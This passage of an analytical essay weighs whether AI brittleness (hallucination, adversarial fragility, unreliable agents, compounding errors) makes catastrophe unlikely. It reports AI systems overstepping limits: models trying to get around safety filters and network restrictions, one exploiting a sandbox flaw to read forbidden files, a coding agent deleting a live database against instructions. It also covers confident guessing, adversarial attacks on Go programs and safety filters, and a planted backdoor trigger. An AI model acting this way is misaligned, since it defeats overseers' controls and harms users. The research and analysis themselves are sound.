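The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that grading keeps hallucination going is harder to establish, and the paper does not test it by training models under both kinds of grading. It reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right. The tuned model's probabilities matched less well. That suggests tuning can spoil a usable measure of uncertainty that the model already had. If so, this kind of brittleness comes partly from developers' choices, and they could fix it faster than they could overcome a fundamental limit of the technology.

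### What the measured rates show

Evidence that newer models guess more goes back to 2024, when Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* in Nature. According to the summary in *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, early models often avoided questions, while larger and more heavily tuned ones were much more likely to give sensible-looking wrong answers. People checking the answers often missed errors on difficult questions. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, an outside researcher, told Science Media Centre Spain that the paper found larger models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simple ones. Practitioners could fairly cite the study as evidence that scale was making silent failure worse.

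Later models complicate this. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark that uses roughly the scoring Kalai and colleagues recommend. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The 6,000 questions test what the model can recall from training. The final score ranges from −100 to 100.

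At the benchmark's launch, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* then reported that Google's new model scored 13 and that only four of 40 models scored above zero. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a top score of 33. The September edition of its *AA-Omniscience* ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the harder set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon the top score of 54.

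The net score combines how much a model can recall with how readily it abstains. The published figures make it possible to separate them approximately:

| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Wrong answers as a share of all that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
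| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

The last column is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April, but when it didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. On the newer questions, Claude Fable 5.1 answers more of them correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also makes more than four times as many errors, while Carbon abstains far more often. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of only 4%.

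A low rate on its own doesn't mean that a model is knowledgeable. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. By definition, this means it gave a partial answer or no answer to 99% of the questions it did not get right.

The developers' own reports show no steady decline either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes that model as more prone to hallucination than the earlier Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also reports that, on questions without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. This small change fits the trend that Zhou and colleagues described, but Gemini 4 Carbon, a much more capable model than theirs,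 also abstains often. Their result now looks like a consequence of how developers tuned models at the time rather than an inevitable effect of scale.

Error rates in everyday use are much lower than on hard recall questions. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, down from 12.9% for GPT-4o. Aigazine reports OpenAI's later figures from prompts that imitate real ChatGPT conversations: 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But a reply can contain many claims, and 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies had at least one major error. These figures reflect the errors users encounter, but they measure recall only if the model could not search for the answer.

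Several studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found that search reduces hallucinations, but a model may still guess when the search turns up nothing. Search also does not correct reasoning mistakes. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which uses extra computation to write out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

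### Whether false answers prevent a catastrophe

Invented facts hinder a system that has to act on them. A plan to break into a network fails if it relies on an invented password, and in a real cyber campaign the attackers' model produced made-up findings. Someone using a model for a long project may also build several steps on a false claim before discovering it. This is the best support hallucination gives to premise 3, and invented facts would remain a serious obstacle if the model could only produce text.

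An agent with tools can easily check many of its claims. If it invents a password, the login fails, and if its code calls a function that doesn't exist, the computer returns an error message. Ordinary software thus makes visible some failures that would otherwise be silent. The agent still has to respond sensibly to the error, but it no longer has to recall every fact correctly. A model that declines to answer also helps, by showing its user which facts are missing.

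Some claims are much harder to check. It may take months of laboratory work to find out whether a change to a pathogen would have the intended effect, and no quick test can establish how a government will respond to a threat. An agent relying on such claims is in the same position as the finance engineer whose answers came two weeks late or never. The brittleness argument is therefore stronger for a catastrophe that depends on slow or unrepeatable steps than for one that consists mostly of work on computers.

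Silent failure also makes it harder for people to notice that a system has become dangerous. If a drop in accuracy can be mistaken for normal variation, so can early signs that an agent is exceeding its permissions, and staff who ignore most alerts may miss an important one. Relying on users to catch errors isn't safe either. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers on the Nature paper, says that people tend to rely too much on models and can't recognise their incorrect results.

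Anthropic says its internal monitoring of Opus 5 caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and were aimed at completing the user's task. The low rate is somewhat reassuring, but it includes only the attempts that the monitoring detected. An outside testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

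## Adversarial fragility

Attackers design adversarial examples, whereas distribution shift, silent failure and hallucination happen without anyone intending them. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against an opponent who chooses its inputs.

### How tiny changes add up

The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts with a very simple classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every number that has a positive weight by ε and lower every number that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score the same way. For n numbers and an average weight of size m:

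change in score = ε × m × n

In an invented example, an image has 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the classifier's weights have an average size of 0.5. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, which is hard to see. Each change raises the score by only 0.005 on average, but 1,000 of them raise it by 5. If the original score was −2, which a standard classifier turns into a 12% probability that the image shows a cat, the new score is 3 and the probability is 95%. With ten pixels, the same attack would add only 0.05 to the score and leave the probability at about 12%.

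Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its effects mostly cancel out. If all 1,000 weights have the same size, noise typically shifts the score by about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of the shift from the attack. Engineers who test a model on slightly noisy pictures can easily miss the weakness.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though more complicated than a weighted sum, behave in nearly linear ways because designers make them easier to train. An attacker can calculate how a network's error changes with each pixel and nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits, changing pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range left the digits readable to people but gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An invisible change was enough to make a larger network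 misclassify a photograph.

Later work disputes that the explanation for simple classifiers extends to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions the attack uses, whereas the explanation assumes they are close to linear there. The calculation is still correct for simple models, and the attack based on it works, but deep networks seem to need another explanation.

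*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. In small colour images made of 3,072 numbers, natural pictures of one class, such as cats, vary in only about 20 independent ways. But the images that a standard network confidently labels as cats, most of which look like noise to a person, vary in about 3,060. These images fill so much of the space of possible images that a small change can turn almost any picture of a dog into one of them. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently labelled images varied in fewer independent ways were harder to fool, though even the most robust remained far from human perception.

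The same study is some evidence against the hope that broad training data will cure brittleness, because it found the same weakness in CLIP, which did so well on natural changes in its inputs. For CLIP's full-size images, the set that strongly matches a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" has more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, and the set that matches a string of random letters is about as large.

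### A superhuman program with a simple weakness

Programs play Go far better than any human and learn by playing against an opponent, so the game is a fair test of whether models are easy to fool because they aren't yet good enough at their tasks. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

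KataGo looks ahead at possible continuations before each move. When it examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of 1,000 games to the attacker. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Although KataGo checks thousands of positions before each move, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often detected the threat only one move before the capture.

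People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since repeated the exploit against several leading programs.

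KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained program in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and tried two other repairs. They alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

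| Repair | Win rate of known attacks afterwards | Win rate of a new attack | Positions the program examined per move against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on example positions, version of December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few per cent | 81% | 512 |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

All three new attacks in the table are variants of the ring trick. The differences between them are subtle to people, who would find none harder to defend against than the others. The developers' May 2024 version, which had even more training on such positions, lost 56% of games to another variant while examining 65,536 positions per move. A different kind of attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, won 91% of games against the December version, which was examining 512 positions per move.

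The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that beat the nine-round version 81% of the time won only 4% of games once the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But training that attacker took less than 5% as much computation as training the program, and another attacker, trained with 26% as much, won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that within their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as repairing them. Wang and colleagues think that far more training of this kind could plausibly make exploiting KataGo require a prohibitive amount of computation.

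These experiments count against premise 3 as practitioners usually argue it. KataGo is brittle by any reasonable definition, yet it still beats any professional who doesn't know the ring attack. A system can be superhuman on average and still fail badly in the worst case, so finding absurd failures in it does not show that it lacks competence elsewhere. However, Go has fixed rules and a small set of legal moves, so these results don't show how competent a system would be in the open world.

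### What size, training and thinking time add

Premise 2, that more capable successors will stay brittle, looks stronger here than for distribution shift. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) quotes the researcher Nicholas Carlini's summary of his field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

Making a model larger does not, on its own, reliably protect it from adversarial attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, most of them trained for simple classification tasks. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, an attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, however, one model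 was more than 50 times larger than another but easier to fool, and on a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

Research from 2026 is also mixed on whether larger models are harder to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of reward model, the kind that developers use to rate a language model's answers during training. The middle one was generally the hardest to fool, and one type of attack worked better as size increased. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found that adding capacity reduced errors under attack more than traditional defences did, for the same loss in ordinary performance. But its scaling laws come from simplified linear models.

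Adversarial training, in which engineers attack a model and train it on the results, protects models much better than size alone. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. They also resisted a slightly modified attack better, but no model reliably resisted a very different one.

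The team then compared how much computation attackers and defenders needed. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore its previous success rate by less than doubling its own. So attackers gain faster if the model stays the same size. But attacking larger models took more computation relative to defending them, and if that trend continued, defence would eventually need less computation than attack.

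Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the same data and estimated what it costs to keep the success rate of attacks below 10%:

defence computation ∝ N^0.60

Here N is the size of the model. A model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to train on the same data but only about four times as much to defend, or between 2.6 and 6 times given the uncertainty in the estimate. This is encouraging for developers and counts against premise 2, but it concerns simple classifiers facing a known attack, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading models. In a separate experiment, he planted a hidden behaviour that a certain trigger would set off in models of up to 72 billion parameters. When he knew the trigger, he could remove the behaviour with at most a few hundred training examples, but it survived general safety training in four of the five model sizes. Known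 weaknesses in Go were likewise easy to repair, while unknown ones usually remained.

Training for robustness also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On a standard set of small images, the most robust model classified 93.6% correctly, while the best ordinary model classified 99.5% correctly. The robust model's accuracy fell to 75.3% under a strong set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. A company that rarely faces attackers has little reason to accept lower ordinary accuracy, so some deployed models will probably stay fragile even where a partial remedy exists.

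A newer remedy is to let a model compute for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them to resist the attacks. On many tasks with clear right answers, such as arithmetic, the attacks' success rate tended towards zero as the models used more computation. When 40 human testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, they needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest computation setting and 22.6 at the highest. Extra computation did not help where the rules were ambiguous, because attackers found requests that the rules arguably allowed.

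Later studies narrow the claim. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found similar gains in smaller, freely available models, but also found that longer reasoning consistently made models less robust if attackers could see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust. Extra computation therefore supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it.

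Attackers can still bypass the safeguards of leading language models through requests (jailbreaking) or planted instructions (prompt injection). However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers' work has significantly increased the effort this takes. On this evidence, the weakness will probably persist for some time, as premise 2 claims, but exploiting it is getting harder.

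### Beating a hostile system

Fragility suggests a second argument that the risk is low. Even if an AI system were competent enough to threaten humanity, people might defeat it by finding something it handles absurdly badly, as the Go expert did against KataGo. This version of the brittleness argument is consistent with fragile systems being superhuman. The Go results give it some support, since every repaired program still lost to new attacks, often ones that took a small fraction of the compute used to train the program.

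The developers of a hostile system might be better placed to find its weaknesses than Wang's team, who could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its weights. Developers would have the weights and as many copies as they could run. If they had lost control of the original, an attack developed on a copy might still work against it. The ring attack partly carried over to other Go programs. Without further training, the attacker beat two of them in 6.1% and 3.5% of games, and the human expert did far better against one of these.

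But people would have to find the weakness in time. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before their attack three years later. Their search also relied on conditions that would not hold in a conflict. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker trained, it did nothing to avoid being studied, and each lost game used up only computing time.

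The weakness would also have to still exist when people needed it. KataGo's developers made it resistant to the original attack with a small amount of extra training, and a hostile system could do the same after its first defeat if it had access to its own training or people helping it. Even a flaw that almost certainly exists may therefore give little protection. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 95% chance of having a decisive weakness, that people have a 30% chance of finding it in time if it exists, and that there is then a 50% chance that it is still open when they use it. The chance that fragility saves them is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 14%.

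Fragility also weakens the defenders' tools. Many of the filters that block dangerous requests, and some of the monitors that watch agents, are machine learning models with the same kind of flaw. Howe and colleagues therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the brittleness argument, warning that a sufficiently powerful model could have catastrophic consequences if someone bypassed its safeguards or if it escaped human control. Timing favours the attacker, who can test the filter on a public product for months before doing any harm, whereas people facing a hostile system might not know that they need to exploit its weakness until it has already acted.

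## Capability and reliability in AI agents

Besides an agent's average success rate, researchers use two figures: how likely it is to succeed at least once in several attempts, and how likely it is to succeed in all of them. The first matters to an attacker, who can test a filter for months and fail hundreds of times before getting through once. The second matters to a company whose agent issues refunds, because the company needs it to be right every time.

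Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task. Pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 70% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%. Its chance of succeeding on all five (pass^5) is 0.7^5, or 16.8%.

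Independence is a strong assumption. An agent could also average 70% by always succeeding at seven tasks in ten and always failing at the other three. Both figures, averaged over the tasks, would be 70%, and retrying would not help. Pass@k also matters only to people who can tell which attempt succeeded, and it is easier to check whether a password works than whether a pathogen does.

Pass@k roughly measures capability, and pass^k roughly measures reliability. Practitioners who complain about agents are usually talking about low pass^k. Whether reliability rises with capability matters for premise 2, the claim that more capable successors will stay brittle.

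### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure how reliable AI agents are. They were responding to incidents such as when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields judge a system, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve metrics.

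| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost and computation stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools time out or return errors |
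| Robustness | Environment | How much survives when data formats and field names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much survives when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
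| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, let s be the share of attempts at a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2s − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A task the agent fails all five times also scores 1, because the metric measures consistency, not correctness.

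The overall score is a simple average:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Here consistency is the average of the outcome, action and resource scores, with the two action metrics counting as one. Robustness is the average of its three metrics. Predictability is the Brier score alone, which the team calculates as 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The overall score excludes safety because averaging could hide rare disasters. An agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time and otherwise behaves well would still have a high average.

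Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives two sets of scores, one for each of the study's benchmarks. In the first set, apparently for the harder benchmark, consistency is 0.61, predictability 0.80 and robustness 0.95, which average to 0.79. In the second, consistency is 0.84, predictability 0.84 and robustness 0.97, and the overall figure is 0.89.

### How the team tested the agents

The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that are conceptually simple for people but take several steps, such as finding a fact on the web, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. People typically get more than 90% right. The second, tau-bench, simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should, for example with the right booking changed. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks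 because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, the newest from late 2025. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The four from 2026 are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The conference version also corrects a mistake that readers found in the preprint's calculation of outcome consistency.

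Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the team set the models' temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in how they pick their next words. Results still varied, partly because busy servers group and round calculations differently from moment to moment.

To test robustness, the team had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. They also used software to make some tools fail and to change data formats, such as from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of each task and looked for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

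### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score rose moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, and all three companies' models had similar scores. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tau-bench's limited set of tools and outcomes makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas agents can fail in many more ways on the open web.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the range at 30% to 75%, though those figures predate the correction. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order.

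Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team's explanation is that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between attempts. Weak models may also score well because they fail at the same tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistency. The team gives this explanation for models that became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. The result therefore doesn't show that scale makes agents less dependable at tasks they can do.

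Tool failures and changes of format had little effect on the agents, but the fault test was mild. The software triggered a fault in 20% of calls and then, according to the team's outline of the code, made up to three attempts to recover, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. At those rates, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have ended in a lasting error. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with a badly broken tool.

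Rewording the request caused more problems, especially on GAIA. An agent that misreads a question on the web may search for the wrong thing and build its later steps on what it finds, whereas a customer service agent that slightly misreads a request still takes one of a few valid actions.

Calibration improved noticeably. Earlier models often gave high confidence ratings to tasks they had failed, while recent ones, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, gave ratings closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. All the agents remained badly overconfident on tau-bench, though newer Claude models did somewhat better.

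An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its ratings which answers to check. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, showed no clear improvement on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. It generally improved on tau-bench, but from a low starting point. For most models on tau-bench, discarding the lowest-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

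GPT-5.5's scores show how an agent can have this weakness and still get a respectable predictability score. In its second set of scores, its accuracy is 79.5% and its predictability is 0.84. An agent with the same accuracy that reported 79.5% confidence on every task would also have a predictability of 0.84 (1 − 0.795 × 0.205).

Poor discrimination between successes and failures gives some support to premise 3, the claim that a catastrophe requires a competence that brittle systems lack, because an agent can't repair a mistake it hasn't detected. However, the agents rated themselves after finishing, without any new evidence, so the ratings don't measure how well an agent would use error messages while working.

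The newest models broke far fewer rules on tau-bench than earlier ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare. This is good news for companies that deploy agents, but it doesn't show how much harm agents could do if they broke the rules.

Models that work through a problem before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though they gained more in accuracy than in reliability. They were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on tau-bench.

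### Fewer failures with the same score

The metrics are designed so that a more accurate agent does not automatically get a higher reliability score. This lets researchers study reliability separately from accuracy, but it also means an agent can fail much less often while its reliability score hardly changes.

A hypothetical agent completes 40% of its tasks normally and 36% when users reword their requests. Its successor completes 80% and 72%. Robustness is the second figure divided by the first, so both agents score 0.9, but the successor fails 28% of reworded tasks, compared with 64% for the original.

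Outcome consistency can even fall while an agent improves. The table gives the values for a single task, assuming independent attempts and enough of them to measure the success rate precisely:

| Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 0.64 |

When an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, the agent becomes much more useful to anyone who can retry, but its consistency score drops to zero. At 90%, it is far better in practice than at 10%, yet its consistency score is the same. (With only five attempts, the metric overstates consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average about 0.2 instead of zero, because five attempts often give a lopsided result.) Reliability scores can therefore rise slowly while agents progress quickly towards dangerous competence.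 Checking whether this is happening requires looking at pass@k and pass^k directly.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from this. In the meantime, two equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail. Engineers can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but they can't do this if its failures are unpredictable. This is a good answer for a company deciding what to deploy in 2026, but it is less helpful for estimating the risk of catastrophe over several decades, since agents may come much closer to perfect accuracy in that time.

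### Limits of the evidence

The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the study used only 26 tasks from tau-bench, so the result of a single task changes accuracy there by almost four points. The tasks are also short. The team stopped agents after ten minutes on GAIA and five on tau-bench, so the results don't measure how reliable agents are on projects that take a person days. Researchers study reliability on longer tasks using time horizons, the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate.

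Some of the team's choices probably made agents look more reliable than they are. The team left out adversarial attacks, used a mild fault test, and set the temperature to zero, which reduces variation that users may see in practice. Other choices may have had the opposite effect, since the team used one set of connecting software for each benchmark and did not test more advanced products such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

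Mistakes in a benchmark can also look like brittleness in a model. The agents almost always scored better on predictability across the 26 checked tasks than across all 50. On a faulty task, an agent could be confident and right but be marked wrong by the answer key, which made it appear overconfident.

Although the tests included no attackers, Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to questions about the security of agents, lists "harms of wildly varying severity" among the failings the researchers measured.

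### Newer models and a different account of failure

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, also covers 15 agents and shows small improvements. Toloka, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, provides evidence on a later model.

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with two versions of its successor, Sol and Terra, on 711 business tasks. Both versions beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of agents. On Toloka's tasks, at matching levels of inference compute, Sol scored about 4 points lower than GPT-5.5 and Terra about 7 to 9 points lower. The newer models more often found the right information but then kept acting, for example by creating duplicate records. This is a clear example of a generally more capable model doing worse at particular work. But the comparison covers only one change of model generation, and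 outsiders can't check the tasks because they are private.

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* argues that agents don't fail at random. It reports that a retry usually produces the same wrong answer, models from rival companies fail at the same tasks in the same way, and upgrades don't help. The best model reliably completed 52% of routine business tasks.

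If this is true of most work, pass@5 is much closer to the success rate of a single attempt than it would be if attempts were independent. That would considerably strengthen the brittleness argument, because running a weak agent again would do little to make up for its failures. The Princeton results are more mixed, since low outcome consistency means that agents succeed at many tasks on some attempts and fail on others. Toloka also has a commercial interest in finding faults that better data might fix. Still, anyone who cites high pass@k as a reason for concern should check that it holds for the task in question.

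### Slower progress and the case for lasting brittleness

Rabanser and colleagues expect unreliability to remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it directly. They think it may partly explain why agents have changed the economy only gradually despite doing so well on capability tests. In their essay, they give three reasons why they could be wrong.

Their metrics involve some subjective choices, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Accuracy might also become so high that it no longer matters whether the remaining failures are predictable. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents working alone on high-stakes tasks, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. Finally, reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the preprint's results are extrapolated in a straight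 line, reliability reaches 100% in three years.

The researchers expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they don't expect reliability to rise in a straight line. If each cut took two years, for example, an agent that starts at 90% reliability would reach 99% after two years, 99.9% after four and 99.999% after eight. Reliability would keep improving, but progress would seem slow to a company waiting for 99.999%.

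The study is therefore evidence that reliability lags behind capability, but not that reliability has a ceiling. Premise 2 holds only if brittleness lasts for the whole period the argument covers, and a lag guarantees that only if the period is short. GAIA is the best evidence for a long lag, because reliability on it barely rose over two years while accuracy improved a great deal, and open-ended tasks are closer to the conditions an agent would face outside a test. Practitioners can reasonably expect agents to remain unreliable at such tasks for some time.

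The case for decades of brittleness is much weaker. Calibration and rule-keeping improved noticeably, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for them deliberately, though the companies don't publish enough detail to confirm it. Consistency may have lagged because it is harder to improve or because developers haven't yet prioritized it. These explanations imply very different forecasts, and telling them apart would require measuring consistency before and after a serious attempt to train for it.

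## How errors add up over long tasks, and how they are corrected

The Princeton benchmarks contain only short tasks, whereas a catastrophe would presumably take thousands of steps, and over that many steps even rare errors add up. If every step has to succeed, each one succeeds independently with probability p, and nobody repairs a mistake, then:

P(all n steps succeed) = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99^100). This is the strongest quantitative form of premise 3, and it applies even to an agent that is good at every part of the work.

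| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The table also shows that cutting the error rate to a tenth makes an agent equally dependable on a task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests of short tasks therefore make progress look slower than it is. A rise in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely shows on a test of single steps, but it extends the task that an agent completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. Compounding error is a serious obstacle for an agent with a 1% error rate, but it gives no reason to expect the rate to stay at 1%, as premise 2 requires.

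### A half-life for AI agents

The steps in a real task are hard to count, so researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had professionals attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

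Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the curves. The philosopher Toby Ord supposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its success rate then falls the way a radioactive substance decays. If h is the 50% horizon and t the length of the task:

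success rate = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. To find its horizon at some other success rate q, set 2^(−t/h) equal to q and solve for t:

t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

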